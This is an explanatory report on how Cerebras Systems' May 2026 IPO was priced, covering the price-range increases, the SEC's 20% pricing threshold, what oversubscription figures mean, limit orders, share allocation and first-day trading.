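# Pricing, oversubscription and first-day trading of the Cerebras IPO

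## The company, the sale and the terms used in pricing shares

Cerebras Systems is an American maker of chips and computers for artificial intelligence (AI). In May 2026 it held its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Investors in the offering paid $185 a share. The stock began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on Thursday 14 May at $350 and closed that day at $311.07. The IPO was the largest of the year up to then, according to Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Climbs 68% After Year’s Biggest IPO* (2026).

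### The company

Chipmakers normally print many chips on a round silicon wafer and cut them apart, but Cerebras makes a single processor from each wafer. The current model, the WSE-3, measures 46,225 square millimetres and has 4 trillion transistors. In the final prospectus, the legal document that describes a company and the shares it is selling, Cerebras (2026) said the WSE-3 was 58 times the size of Nvidia's B200 chip. The size is meant to increase speed, because data moves much faster within a chip than between chips, and an AI model moves a great deal of data each time it produces an answer. Cerebras claims its systems produce answers up to 15 times faster than leading systems built on graphics chips, measured on open-source models. Its 2025 revenue was $358.4 million from whole machines and $151.6 million from computing time and other services.

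Investors were interested in Cerebras mainly because of its revenue growth and its contract with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Revenue rose 76%, from $290.3 million in 2024 to $510.0 million in 2025. The OpenAI contract was for 750 megawatts of computing capacity, which Cerebras valued at more than $20 billion, or about forty times its 2025 revenue. SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras raises $1B more for its wafer-size AI chip* (2026) gives a lower value of more than $10 billion, the amount in press reports that winter.

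Investors pricing the shares were mostly valuing Cerebras's future business. Two related customers in the United Arab Emirates, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the technology group G42, accounted for 86% of 2025 revenue. Cerebras reported net income of $237.8 million that year, but this included an accounting gain of $363.3 million on a contract liability, and its operations lost $145.9 million. The $87.9 million profit in some news reports is the part of net income attributable to common shareholders.

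### The road to the sale

The 2026 offering was the company's second attempt to go public. Cerebras (2024) announced its first public filing on 30 September 2024 without a price or a number of shares, and never set either. It withdrew the filing on 3 October 2025, days after raising $1.1 billion privately at a valuation of $8.1 billion, as reported in Bloomberg's *AI Computing, Chip Startup Cerebras Withdraws IPO Registration* (2025). The chief executive, Andrew Feldman, gave no reason at first, but later conceded on LinkedIn that the silence had been a mistake. According to Newsio, Feldman wrote that the business had improved so much since the first filing that the company wanted to file again with newer accounts and an updated strategy.

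Cerebras raised one more private round, the Series H, before the IPO. Accounts differ on whether it took place in January or February 2026. Investors signed the purchase agreement in January and bought their shares in several closings through February. On 3 February, Cerebras (2026) announced that it had completed the round, raising $1 billion at a valuation of about $23 billion, including the new money. Investors paid $89.0156 a share, up from $36.2324 in the round of the previous autumn. Cerebras and OpenAI signed their contract in December, between the two rounds.

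Cerebras had meanwhile filed again with the regulator, confidentially on 22 December 2025 and then publicly on 17 April 2026. Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems files for an estimated $2 billion IPO* (2026) estimated that the offering would raise $2 billion. Four weeks later the company sold $5.55 billion of stock, not counting any extra shares.

### How a US IPO is priced

The usual procedure has eight steps, and Cerebras went through all of them.

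1. The company files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. The prospectus is its main part. Early versions leave out the price and the number of shares, as the Cerebras filing of April did.

2. The company and its underwriters choose a price range. Underwriters are the banks that buy the new shares from the company and sell them on to investors; Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Barclays and UBS led the group here. The price range is the lowest and highest price per share at which they market the offering, and it goes into the preliminary prospectus. Cerebras (2026) opened on 4 May with 28 million shares at $115 to $125. A range commits nobody. The company can file a new one, as Cerebras did a week later, or settle on a price outside it.

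3. Managers and bankers present the company to large investors in a series of meetings, the roadshow. At this stage the SEC has not yet declared the registration effective, and until it does, nobody may sell the shares or accept an offer to buy them. Investors can say what they would like to buy, but they have not bought anything.

4. The underwriters collect these requests in the order book, their record of how many shares each investor asks for and at what price. Some investors name only a quantity. A limit order states the number of shares and also the highest price the investor will pay, and Cerebras asked institutions for orders of this kind, according to Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Seeks $4.8 Billion in Upsized IPO* (2026). Oversubscription is the number of shares ordered divided by the number offered, so orders for 56 million shares in an offering of 28 million make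 an oversubscription of two.

5. The company and the lead banks agree on the offer price, which investors in the IPO pay before trading starts. Cerebras describes this step in its prospectus as a negotiation, and names among the factors its prospects, its recent sales and earnings, and the market prices of similar companies. Orders do not appear among the factors it names, although Bloomberg's reporters linked the rise in the range that week to demand. The banks keep a fee, the underwriting discount, which is the gap between what investors pay and what the company receives. It came to $4.3475 a share and left Cerebras with $180.6525.

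6. The underwriters decide on allocations, the number of shares each investor gets at the offer price. With a long order book most investors get less than they asked for. Cerebras also had the banks set aside up to 1.5 million shares for long-serving employees and for people its management picked, who could include business contacts, friends and family.

7. The stock opens on the exchange. Nasdaq matches buy and sell orders, and the price of the first trade is the opening price. People who got too few shares in the allocation, or none, can now bid for them. The SEC's *Initial Public Offerings*, a short notice for investors, gives this as the reason why a "hot" IPO can open far above its offer price: only trading can satisfy the excess demand completely.

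8. Buyers in the IPO pay for their shares and receive them, and the company gets its money. For Cerebras this was on Friday 15 May, a day after trading began. Cerebras (2026) announced that day that the underwriters had also used their over-allotment option in full. This option, also called the greenshoe, is the underwriters' right to buy extra shares from the company at the offer price less their fee. Here it covered up to 4.5 million shares and ran for 30 days.

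### Offer price, opening price and closing price

Different people set each of these three prices, using different methods. News reports often treat the prices as if one party had first asked $185 and then changed its mind.

Cerebras and a few banks negotiated the offer price of $185, using the order book to set one price for 30 million shares. The opening price of $350 was the price at which Nasdaq could match the orders that had come in by the time of the first trade, from anyone with a brokerage account who wanted to buy and from the few holders who were free to sell. The closing price of $311.07 came at the end of the same session, hours later, when many of the buyers and sellers were different people. The stock had traded as high as $385 during the session, according to Axios' *Cerebras success could lead to IPO wave*.

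The first-day return is the percentage by which the first closing price exceeds the offer price. For Cerebras it was 68%, but only investors with an allocation could earn it. Someone who bought in the first trade and held until the close lost 11%.

Trading on 14 May did not change what Cerebras received for the shares it had sold, because when one investor sells to another at $350, the money goes to the seller. This is why the gap between the first closing price and the offer price, multiplied by the number of shares sold in the IPO, is called "money left on the table". Whether a company could have collected that sum is disputed.

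### What Cerebras sold

Cerebras sold only new shares in the offering, and no existing shareholder sold any. The company therefore received the $5.55 billion raised, minus $130.4 million for the banks and about $11.1 million in other costs. It set aside $416.1 million for taxes due on employees' stock awards and assigned the rest to general corporate purposes, which leaves its use open.

Cerebras has three classes of common stock with the same economic rights but different voting rights. The public bought Class A shares, which have one vote each, while founders, employees and earlier investors held Class B shares, which have 20. Class N shares have no vote; OpenAI and Amazon's cloud division have the right to acquire them if they buy enough computing capacity. Based on the prospectus's count of 30 million Class A and 185.1 million Class B shares, the new investors got 13.9% of the company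 and about 0.8% of the votes. A Class B share converts to a Class A share when its owner sells it, except in a few permitted transfers, so each sale by an early investor increases the remaining Class B holders' percentage of the vote. Cerebras warned in the prospectus that this concentrated control could hurt the share price.

At the $185 IPO price, the 215.1 million shares outstanding after the offering were worth $39.8 billion. A fully diluted valuation also counts shares that could be created from options, stock awards and warrants (rights to buy new shares at a fixed price). The prospectus lists about 89 million of these potential shares, which raises the value to more than $56 billion. Some of them are unlikely to be issued: OpenAI's warrant alone covers 33.4 million shares, and OpenAI gets all of them only if it buys 2 gigawatts of capacity, well over twice what it has ordered. The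 $23 billion valuation from February must also include potential shares, since 185.1 million shares at $89.0156 come to only $16.5 billion. It is safer to compare prices per share, and IPO investors paid a little more than twice the Series H price from a few months before.

Existing shareholders could sell few of their shares on the first day. Nearly all of these shares were under a lock-up, an agreement that bars existing holders from selling for a set period after the IPO, or under a similar clause in an older contract. These restrictions end in stages, the last no later than 180 days after the date of the prospectus. Employees below the top executives could sell a small part of their holdings from the first morning. The rest of the float, meaning the shares that can be traded at a given time, consisted of the shares the underwriters had just sold.

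### The twelve days from launch to delivery

Cerebras disclosed only some of the steps between 4 and 15 May, and reporters learned of others from people involved in the sale. Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Is Said to Plan Raising IPO Price Range* (2026) reported a first plan to raise the range, to $125 to $135, which Cerebras never filed. Two days later, Reuters reported the higher range that the company did file, in a story relayed by Bloomberg's *Cerebras to Boost Price of IPO to as High as $160* (2026). The evening before pricing, Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Is Said to Guide IPO Pricing Above Range* (2026) reported that the price was now expected to exceed even that range.

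The offering grew 59% in dollars from the top of the first price range. Nearly all of the increase came from the price, which rose 48%, while the number of shares rose 7%. Proceeds in the table are the price times the number of shares, before the banks' fee. Trading began on a Thursday, though some reports give the wrong weekday.

| Date, May 2026 | Event | Price per share | Shares | Proceeds | Source |
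|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 4 | Cerebras launches the offering | $115–125 | 28 million | $3.22–3.50 billion | Cerebras |
| Fri 8 | Press report of a higher range, never filed | $125–135 | 28 million | $3.50–3.78 billion | Bloomberg |
| Sun 10 | Press report of a much higher range and more shares | $150–160 | 30 million | $4.50–4.80 billion | Bloomberg |
| Mon 11 | Cerebras files the new range | $150–160 | 30 million | $4.50–4.80 billion | Bloomberg |
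| Tue 12 | Investors hear that the price will exceed the range | above $160 | 30 million | above $4.80 billion | Bloomberg |
| Wed 13 | Cerebras and the banks set the offer price | $185 | 30 million | $5.55 billion | Cerebras |
| Thu 14 | Trading begins on Nasdaq | $350 at the open, $311.07 at the close | no new shares | none for Cerebras | Axios, Bloomberg |
| Fri 15 | Delivery of the shares, including the 4.5 million extra | $185 | 34.5 million | $6.38 billion | Cerebras |

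## Setting the price range and raising it

### How banks arrive at a first range

A private company has no market price, so its banks have to estimate one. They usually take listed companies in a similar business, divide each one's market value by its revenue or profit, and apply the resulting multiple to the company going public. This method was hard to apply to Cerebras because its operations lost money in 2025, so a multiple of profit meant little, and 2025 revenue was a poor guide to the value of a company that had just signed the OpenAI contract. At $120, the midpoint of the first range, the shares outstanding after the sale would have been worth $25.6 billion, or 50 times 2025 revenue.

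For fast-growing companies, banks rely more on forecasts. US companies seldom publish forecasts in a prospectus, so the underwriters' analysts build their own. The results depend heavily on the assumptions. In a made-up example, an analyst expects revenue of $4 billion in 2028 and assumes the market will then value the company at ten times revenue, or $40 billion. Discounting that by 15% a year for two years gives $30.2 billion today, or about $142 for each of 213 million shares. Banks commonly take off another 10% to 15% because investors want a discount on a stock with no trading history. A 15% cut gives $121 a share. If the analyst assumes 13 times revenue instead of ten, the same steps give $157.

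Banks also talk to large investors before the roadshow. Cerebras had indications of interest for more than $10 billion of shares before the formal launch, Bloomberg reported, citing Reuters. That was nearly three times the $3.5 billion the company later sought at the top of its first price range. But investors can give such indications before there is a price, so the banks could not work out a price from that total.

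Recent private deals were another guide to the price. Investors had paid $89.02 a share in the Series H round that winter, and in March Cerebras agreed to give Amazon's cloud division a warrant to buy shares at $100. The bottom of the first range, $115, was 29% above the Series H price.

### Why banks often start low

A range that is too low is easier to correct than one that is too high. Investors cannot see the order book, so they treat a change in the range as news about demand. When the company raises the range, some investors increase their orders because they learn that others are willing to pay more. A cut shows them that others have stayed away, so some withdraw, which can force a further cut. Cooley's *Final Changes* (2025), a law firm's handbook on changing the size of an IPO, describes a raised range as a possible marketing signal and warns that filing an amendment when demand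 is low can show the market that the deal is going badly.

The law requires the price range in a preliminary prospectus to be a "bona fide estimate", so a company may give a cautious range only if it believes that range.

Starting low can also hold down the final price. Investors who have planned around $120 may resist a much higher price that they would have accepted at the start, and offer prices usually rise by less than demand would support.

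It is unclear whether the banks deliberately started low with Cerebras. The $10 billion of early interest suggests they knew they had room to go higher. But the first increase they reportedly planned was only $10 a share, which suggests the later demand surprised them too.

### From $115 to $185

Cerebras published its first price range on 4 May in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), offering 28 million shares at $115 to $125 each, plus an over-allotment option of 4.2 million. On Friday 8 May, Bloomberg reported that the company expected to raise the range to $125 to $135 as soon as Monday, and that investors had ordered more than 20 times the shares available. The new range would have raised the midpoint by 8%, to $130.

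By Sunday the company was considering a much more ambitious plan, with a price range of $150 to $160 and 30 million shares, Wang (2026) reported for Reuters in *Cerebras to raise IPO price range to $150-$160 as demand surges*. The bottom of this range was 20% above the top of the existing one. Both news reports attributed the increase to growing demand. New orders may have come in over the weekend, or Bloomberg's sources may have known only an earlier version of the plan. As of Monday, the terms could still change before pricing, according to Quartz (2026), which cited CNBC.

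Cerebras filed the higher range that day, 11 May, in Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It also increased the over-allotment option to 4.5 million shares, which kept the option at 15% of the offering. News reports gave three different sizes for the same deal:

- $4.7 billion in Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems ups shares, raises range to $150 to $160* (2026), which used the midpoint of the range.
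- $4.8 billion in Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Seeks $4.8 Billion in Upsized US IPO* (2026), which used the top.
- $5.52 billion in MT Newswires' *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Could Raise Up To $5.52 Billion in Upsized IPO* (2026), which matches the top price with the over-allotment shares included.

Amending a prospectus during a roadshow is risky. The company needs new auditor consents and must address any further SEC comments, and Cooley warns that markets could fall or investors could change their minds during a delay. Cerebras avoided a delay. Its current and former auditors, KPMG and BDO, both signed consents dated 11 May, and the company priced the IPO on 13 May, as expected.

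Cerebras did not file a third range. Bloomberg reported that on Tuesday 12 May the company was telling prospective investors to expect a price above $160. Such guidance lets investors reconsider their limits without the company having to file another amendment. The next day Cerebras (2026) announced a price of $185.

The midpoint of the price range rose 29%, from $120 to $155, and the offer price was 19% above the new midpoint, for a total increase of 54%. The company's valuation went from 50 to 65 to 78 times its 2025 revenue in nine days. The revenue figure was the same throughout, so the change came from what the banks had learned about investors' willingness to pay.

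### Raising the price or selling more shares

Between the top of the first range and the final price, the proceeds rose by $2.05 billion, not counting the over-allotment shares. The increase has three parts:

- $1.68 billion from selling the original 28 million shares for $60 more each.
- $250 million from selling two million more shares at the original $125.
- $120 million from the extra $60 on those two million shares.

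The higher price alone therefore accounts for 82% of the increase, and the added shares alone for 12%.

Cerebras told investors that, starting from $155 a share, each extra dollar on the price would bring in about $29.0 million after costs, and each extra million shares about $150.0 million. Selling two million more shares would therefore raise about as much as adding $10 to the price. Each extra dollar on the price would also increase the taxes Cerebras had to pay on employees' stock awards by about $2.1 million.

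Existing shareholders benefit more from raising a given sum through a higher price than through selling more shares, because a higher price does not reduce their percentage of the company. Selling 28 million new shares would have given the new investors 13.1% of the company instead of the 13.9% they received. To raise $5.55 billion at $125, Cerebras would have had to sell 44.4 million shares, or 19.3% of the company. Voting control was hardly a consideration, because Class A shares carry so few votes.

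A high share price can still lead to dilution later. OpenAI's right to 5.6 million of the shares under its warrant takes effect once Cerebras's market value, based on a 30-day average price, exceeds $40 billion or once OpenAI has made certain payments, whichever comes first. With the over-allotment shares included, $40 billion is roughly $180 a share. The offer price was already close to that level, though only the trading price counts toward the test.

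The prospectus also uses "dilution" to mean the gap between what a new investor pays for a share and the net tangible assets behind it. At $155, the assets came to $25.61 a share, a gap of $129.39. Each extra dollar on the price would widen the gap by $0.87, while each extra million shares sold would narrow it by $0.58, because a new share brings in far more cash than the average tangible assets behind an existing share. By this measure, selling more shares benefits new investors, but tangible assets are a poor guide to the value of a company whose investors are paying for growth.

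Selling more shares also fills more orders at the offer price and enlarges the float, which leaves fewer disappointed investors to bid the stock up on the first day. Raising the price has a similar effect, because investors with lower limits drop out and the rest have less to gain. But the two million additional shares increased supply by only 7%, far too little to fill orders of the size Bloomberg had reported.

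In a much larger offering, Cerebras would have sold more of the company when it might later have been able to get a higher price, and it had no specific use for the extra money. The additional shares could also have pushed the stock price down if demand faded, and up to 171.1 million more were due to be released from lock-up in stages.

### The SEC's rules on pricing outside the range

A company can set its offer price only after the SEC has declared the registration statement effective. Rule 430A lets the company leave the price out of the statement and put it in the final prospectus, so it doesn't have to amend the statement and wait for the SEC to declare it effective again. The law then treats the price as part of the statement from the moment it took effect. *Upsizing or Downsizing IPO*, a guide by Latham & Watkins, the law firm that advised Cerebras, discusses how far a company can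 change its deal in this way without new approval from the SEC.

The rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), sets a threshold of 20%. The starting point is the maximum offering size in the registration statement's fee table. For an offering like this one, that is normally the top of the range times all the registered shares, including those under the over-allotment option. For an increase, the test is:

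offer price × shares ≤ 1.2 × top of the range × registered shares

If the number of shares stays the same, the price can be up to 1.2 times the top of the range. Cooley gives an example with a range of $16 to $18 and 11.5 million shares. At the top of the range the deal is worth $207 million, so it can grow to $248.4 million. A price of $19 with the same number of shares is within that limit, but selling 13.57 million shares at $20 would bring the deal to $271.4 million, which exceeds it.

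Cerebras's filing of 11 May lists a registration fee of $762,312. At the SEC's rate of $138.10 per million dollars, that fee corresponds to a maximum offering of $5.52 billion, which is exactly 34.5 million shares at $160. Adding 20% gives $6.62 billion, or $192 a share. Cerebras sold 34.5 million shares for about $6.38 billion, which was 15.6% above that maximum and so within the 20% threshold.

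The same calculation for all three ranges shows how much the 11 May amendment mattered. The calculation assumes that the company registered every share at the top price and then sold the same number.

| Range | Shares, with option | Maximum size | Plus 20% | Highest price within the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $115–125, filed 4 May | 32.2 million | $4.03 billion | $4.83 billion | $150 |
| $125–135, reported but never filed | 32.2 million | $4.35 billion | $5.22 billion | $162 |
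| $150–160, filed 11 May | 34.5 million | $5.52 billion | $6.62 billion | $192 |

The $185 price was 48% above the top of the first range, far outside the threshold. The smaller increase that Bloomberg reported would also have left $185 outside it. Whatever its value as a signal, the new range let Cerebras price at $185 the same week without relying on a harder legal argument.

The rule also covers price cuts, which companies can measure from the bottom of the range. Under the method in Cooley's handbook, Cerebras could have cut its price to $118 ($150 less 20% of $160) while offering the same number of shares.

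Under SEC guidance (2021), a company that goes beyond 20% needs another amendment only if the change materially alters what it has already disclosed. Cerebras could therefore have priced above the $192 threshold without another amendment if its lawyers had judged the change immaterial, though with more legal risk. So the fact that $185 is just below $192 does not show that the threshold held the price down.

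The $185 price was possible under either of the two options in the separate rules on registration fees. Under Rule 457(a), a company registers a number of shares and can raise the price without paying a further fee. Cooley recommends this to companies that expect strong demand. Under Rule 457(o), a company registers a dollar amount, so Cerebras would have had to register another $862.5 million to go from $160 to $185. It could have done this with a short extra filing that takes effect at once, provided that it stayed within a 20% limit and filed before the banks confirmed investors' orders.

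Investors can still sue a company that meets the 20% test if the information they had when the banks confirmed their orders was misleading. The company must therefore tell them before then about any important consequence of a new price, such as a change in its spending plans because it is raising more money. Cooley suggests preparing for this by showing in the preliminary prospectus how the main figures would change with the price and the number of shares. Cerebras did this by estimating the effect of each one-dollar change in the price and each change of one million shares. Its stated plans for the money were also broad enough to cover a larger amount.

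## Collecting orders and what "20 times oversubscribed" means

### How an order book works

While a company's managers meet investors, the underwriters' salespeople collect orders. The lead bank, Morgan Stanley in this IPO, combines them in a single book. The book lists the size of each order and any price limit, and banks usually also note whether the investor met the managers and how long it tends to hold new stocks.

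Investors can raise, cut or cancel their orders until the banks confirm them after pricing. A fund with a price limit of $160 could still raise that limit or cancel its order after the 12 May price guidance reported by Bloomberg.

Once the company and the banks set the price, orders with lower price limits drop out. If the remaining orders exceed the supply, the banks have to ration the shares. The simplest way is to give every investor the same fraction of its order. With orders for 560 million shares and 28 million to sell, that fraction is 5%, so an investor who asked for a million shares gets 50,000. US banks are allowed to divide the shares unequally and normally do so.

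### Where the 20-times figure came from

The $10 billion of interest before the launch, which Bloomberg relayed from Reuters, would have bought about 83 million shares at $120.

The 20-times figure dates from Friday 8 May, the fifth day of the offering, and Bloomberg attributed it to unnamed people familiar with the matter. Twenty times the 28 million shares then on offer is 560 million shares, worth $67.2 billion at $120, the midpoint of the price range at the time. If the 4.2 million over-allotment shares are included in the offering, orders would total 644 million shares.

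Investors very probably did not want to own that much of Cerebras. The company would have only about 213 million shares outstanding after the sale, and they had ordered more than two and a half times that number. Their orders were worth three times the $22.3 billion that all US IPOs in 2026 had raised by 13 May, a total that Reuters' *Cerebras prices IPO at $185 per share to raise $5.55 billion* (2026) attributes to the data company Dealogic.

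The same Reuters story repeated the 20-times figure next to the final price of $185, although the figure referred to orders investors had placed before Cerebras raised its range. Other articles then treated it as demand at $185.

After pricing, the chief executive, Andrew Feldman, gave a higher figure. "The book was 25 times oversubscribed," he told Levine (2026) in an interview for *How Cerebras Disrupted Chips—and Maybe the Future of IPOs*. Durán reports in *Cerebras nearly doubles in Nasdaq debut, capping largest US semiconductor listing* that Feldman also told Bloomberg the ratio was more than 25. This is better evidence than the first figure because it comes from a named person who could have seen the book. For an offering of 30 million shares, a ratio of 25 means orders for 750 million shares. But Feldman did not say at what price, and the total may include orders with limits below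 $185.

The number of shares investors wanted at $185 is not public. It must have been at least 34.5 million, since the banks sold that many, including the over-allotment. Reports that funds got far fewer shares than they asked for suggest it was well above that.

### Why investors order more than they want

Suppose a fund wants 100,000 shares and has heard that the offering is 20 times oversubscribed. If the banks allocate shares in proportion to orders, it will get only 5,000 if it orders 100,000. So it orders two million shares, worth $240 million at $120 each, hoping to get the 100,000 it wants, which would cost $12 million.

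Other funds do the same, so none of them gains an advantage. Suppose investors really want 56 million shares, twice the number on offer, and each one asks for 20 times what it wants. The book contains orders for 1.12 billion shares, and the offering is 40 times oversubscribed. Everyone gets 2.5% of their order, so the fund that asked for two million shares gets 50,000. A fund that had ordered only the 100,000 it wanted would get 2,500. Investors who expect this next time will exaggerate even more.

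A fund that exaggerates its order takes some risk. If demand collapsed, it could be offered all two million shares it requested, which would cost $370 million at the final price. It could cancel before the banks confirmed its order, but the banks would remember this when they allocated the next IPO. With the press reporting 20 times oversubscription, however, a full allocation was very unlikely.

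Investors also had a strong reason to want shares at the offer price, whatever they thought of the company. On Trade.xyz, a cryptocurrency trading venue, people could already bet on the stock's price after listing. The contract stood at $280 to $300 at the end of the first week, more than double the IPO's price range at the time, according to Arrakis Finance's *What Trade.xyz's Cerebras market tells us about the Pre-IPO summer* (2026), an article that promotes such contracts. Trading in the contract totaled only $70.7 million over twelve days, but anyone who believed its price could expect a quick profit on every share the banks allotted them.

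The ratio also depends on how many shares a company offers. With orders for the same 560 million shares, Cerebras would have been 40 times oversubscribed if it had offered 14 million shares, and 10 times if it had offered 56 million. This makes it hard to compare demand for different IPOs by their ratios.

A high ratio also doesn't guarantee that the stock will rise. Individual investors in South Korea oversubscribed an AI infrastructure company's IPO 400 times, but the stock fell 32% on its first day (Ehsan, 2026, *Retail Investors Oversubscribed This AI IPO 400 Times. It Fell 32% Anyway*).

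### Limit orders and how a bank reads them

Taken literally, an order without a price means that the investor will buy at any price, which is rarely true. A book full of such orders shows the banks that many investors want shares at around $120, but not how many would drop out at $160 or $185.

Cerebras tried to avoid this problem from the start by requiring limit orders from institutions. Morgan Stanley wanted to use them to gauge true demand at different valuations, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Cerebras Requires Limit Orders From IPO Buyers as Demand Grows* (2026), published on 5 May, the day after the launch.

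When orders have price limits, the bank can add up those that remain valid at each possible price. It then has to estimate how much of each order is real, usually from the investor's size and its behaviour in earlier IPOs. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for an offering of 30 million shares. They are not an estimate of the Cerebras book.

| Offer price | Shares ordered at this price or higher | Oversubscription | Bank's estimate of real demand | Real demand divided by shares offered |
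|---|---|---|---|---|
| $140 | 600 million | 20.0 | 71 million | 2.4 |
| $160 | 500 million | 16.7 | 61 million | 2.0 |
| $180 | 320 million | 10.7 | 43 million | 1.4 |
| $200 | 170 million | 5.7 | 28 million | 0.9 |

In this example, the bank counts about a sixth of the orders that are good at $200 as real demand, and a tenth of the others. It counts more of the $200 orders because many come from large funds it trusts. The press could truthfully report that the offering was 20 times oversubscribed. At $200 it would still look almost six times oversubscribed, yet the bank expects to have two million shares left over. At $180 the bank expects to sell every share, with some investors getting fewer than they want.

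The result depends heavily on the bank's guesses. If the bank counted a fifth of the top orders instead of a sixth, it would estimate real demand at $200 to be 34 million shares, enough to sell the whole offering. The company would then raise $600 million more than at $180. An experienced bank has seen how the same funds behaved in many other offerings, while the company has to rely largely on the bank's judgment.

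Limit orders therefore solve only part of the problem, because the fund that wants 100,000 shares can still order two million at a limit of $185. That limit may also not be the most it would pay. Every investor pays the same offer price, so naming a high limit does not make a fund pay more. A low limit might help hold the price down, but in a crowded book a single fund has little influence on the price and could get no shares if the price is set above its limit. A large fund whose order the banks watch closely has more reason to name a low price at first and raise it later.

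Companies have used similar methods before, with very different first-day results. Unity Software, DoorDash and Airbnb all asked institutions for prices and quantities in their 2020 IPOs. Unity rose 31% on its first day, DoorDash 86% and Airbnb 113%. Google went further in 2004 with an auction in which individuals could also bid, and its stock rose 18%. Cerebras rose 68%, which puts it in the middle of this group.

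These cases are too few to show whether limit orders reduce the first-day return, especially as three come from the same hot market. But they do show that a stock can double even when the company has collected limits from investors. One reason is that the book covers only the people who order shares in the IPO, while anyone with a brokerage account can buy when trading opens. A company can also see demand at a higher price and decide not to charge it.

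### Choosing who gets the shares

Proportional rationing is simple and hard to abuse, but it rewards investors who exaggerate their orders the most. A lottery, or a small equal allocation for everyone, removes most of the incentive to exaggerate. Brokers sometimes use these methods for individuals, but the methods work poorly for institutions because a pension fund with a million members would get no more than a small hedge fund.

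In the US, the lead banks usually decide how to allocate the shares, in consultation with the company. They can ignore the inflated part of an order and favour investors who are likely to keep their shares, such as mutual funds that already own similar companies. They can also reward investors who named a useful price early, and some economists explain low IPO prices partly as payment for this information.

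Banks might use the shares to reward their own clients. Investors who receive shares in a popular IPO can sell them at a profit as soon as trading starts, and a bank can give those shares to a hedge fund that pays it large trading commissions. In 2002 Credit Suisse First Boston paid $100 million to settle charges by US regulators that it had given customers IPO shares in return for part of their profits, paid through inflated commissions. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, now bans such deals. Outsiders still find it difficult to tell whether a bank favours a fund because it is a good long-term shareholder or a good client, and many funds are both.

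The banks must also decide how widely to spread the shares. If 100 investors split 30 million shares, they get an average of 300,000 each, worth $55.5 million at the offer price. If 1,000 investors split them, the average falls to 30,000 shares, worth $5.55 million. That is about 0.01% of the assets of a fund with $50 billion under management, too little to justify having an analyst follow the company. Such a fund will either buy many more shares in the market or sell the ones it has.

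Larger allocations to fewer investors give the company shareholders who are more committed, but they leave more investors with nothing. If those shareholders keep their stock, fewer shares are available to trade, and small orders can move the price sharply.

### Who got Cerebras shares

Cerebras and its banks have not published the allocations. Cerebras should know them in some detail, because FINRA requires the lead bank to tell the company what each institution ordered and received. For individual investors, the bank has to report only totals.

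The Cerebras prospectus shows how many of the 30 million shares each bank agreed to buy. Morgan Stanley took 9.8 million, Citigroup and Barclays 5.9 million each, and UBS 3.3 million, for a combined 83%. These numbers don't show which investors then got the shares, because the lead banks usually allocate shares to large institutions from a shared order book, whichever bank formally bought them.

The best account of the outcome is a Wall Street Journal report, relayed by InvestmentNews' *Cerebras IPO explodes onto Nasdaq as AI chip frenzy mints billionaires* (2026). It said that many investors who asked for shares got none and had to buy in the market, and that the funds that did get shares received far fewer than they had requested. This fits a heavily oversubscribed book, but it doesn't show whether a few funds got most of the shares. It also doesn't show how far funds fell short of what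 they wanted, because a fund that ordered two million shares and received 100,000 may have wanted only 100,000.

Later filings give only limited evidence of which funds received shares in the IPO. Large investment managers must disclose the US stocks they held at the end of each quarter, so the first disclosures after the IPO covered holdings on 30 June. By then, a fund could have sold all the shares it received at $185, or received none and bought its shares in the market.

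#### Individual investors

Individuals could get shares through the banks' own brokerage arms or through online brokers. The prospectus allowed the lead banks to set aside shares for online brokers' customers, but gave no number. It also allowed the underwriters to sell shares to other dealers at up to $2.6085 below the offer price, to pay them for finding buyers.

Arrakis Finance says most individual accounts received nothing or very little. That is plausible, but Arrakis gives no data for it and argues in its article that ordinary investors need another way to bet on IPOs.

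An online broker has to ration the shares it receives. Robinhood's *About IPO Access* explains that the method can vary by offering, depending partly on how many shares are available and how many its customers want. Robinhood did not underwrite the Cerebras IPO, but it can offer shares in IPOs it does not underwrite. Customers can also miss out because the price has moved too far, which Robinhood's *Why didn't I get the requested IPO shares?* lists as a common reason. This is a real possibility when the price rises as far as Cerebras's did.

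The underwriters also told Cerebras that they did not intend to sell more than 5% of the shares to discretionary accounts, in which a manager trades without asking the client each time. This limits how many shares a bank can place with clients who have not chosen to buy them.

#### The reserved shares

The reserve of up to 1.5 million shares for long-serving employees and people chosen by management made up 5% of the offering before the over-allotment. Morgan Stanley ran this reserve, which the prospectus calls a directed share programme. Any reserved shares not taken went to the general public on the same terms as the rest.

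If the buyers took all 1.5 million shares, they paid $277.5 million. At the first day's closing price, those shares were worth $466.6 million, a paper gain of $189.1 million. The shares had no lock-up of their own, so buyers could sell immediately unless they were already bound by a lock-up for other reasons.

Such programmes let a company reward employees and customers without paying them in cash. Employees who have waited years for an IPO may also resent it if outside funds can buy shares at $185 and they can't. But every reserved share leaves one fewer for the public, and when the stock is likely to jump, a place in the programme is close to a gift. A company can use it to win favour with a customer's executives, who gain personally while their employer signs the contracts. Cerebras did not name the people it chose, so it is unclear how the reserve was split between employees and business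 contacts.

### Signs of a poor allocation

The most familiar sign is quick resale, known as flipping. An investor who tells the banks it plans to hold for years and then sells in the first hour has taken shares that a more committed investor could have had. Flipping was very tempting in Cerebras's IPO because a fund with 100,000 shares could sell them at the opening price for a profit of $16.5 million.

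Trading volume is a poor measure of flipping. If 30 million shares change hands on the first day, every IPO investor may have sold, or day traders may have traded the same three million shares ten times. The banks can trace early sales through the central depository that records who holds the shares, and can then give the sellers fewer shares in the next IPO. Some brokers also bar individual customers from later offerings if they sell within a set period, often 30 days.

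Some flipping is necessary, however. The lock-up allowed Cerebras's existing holders to sell at most 2.5 million shares on the first morning. If every IPO investor had held on, buyers would have had to compete for those few shares. Banks often allocate some shares to hedge funds that they expect to sell early, so that the stock can trade.

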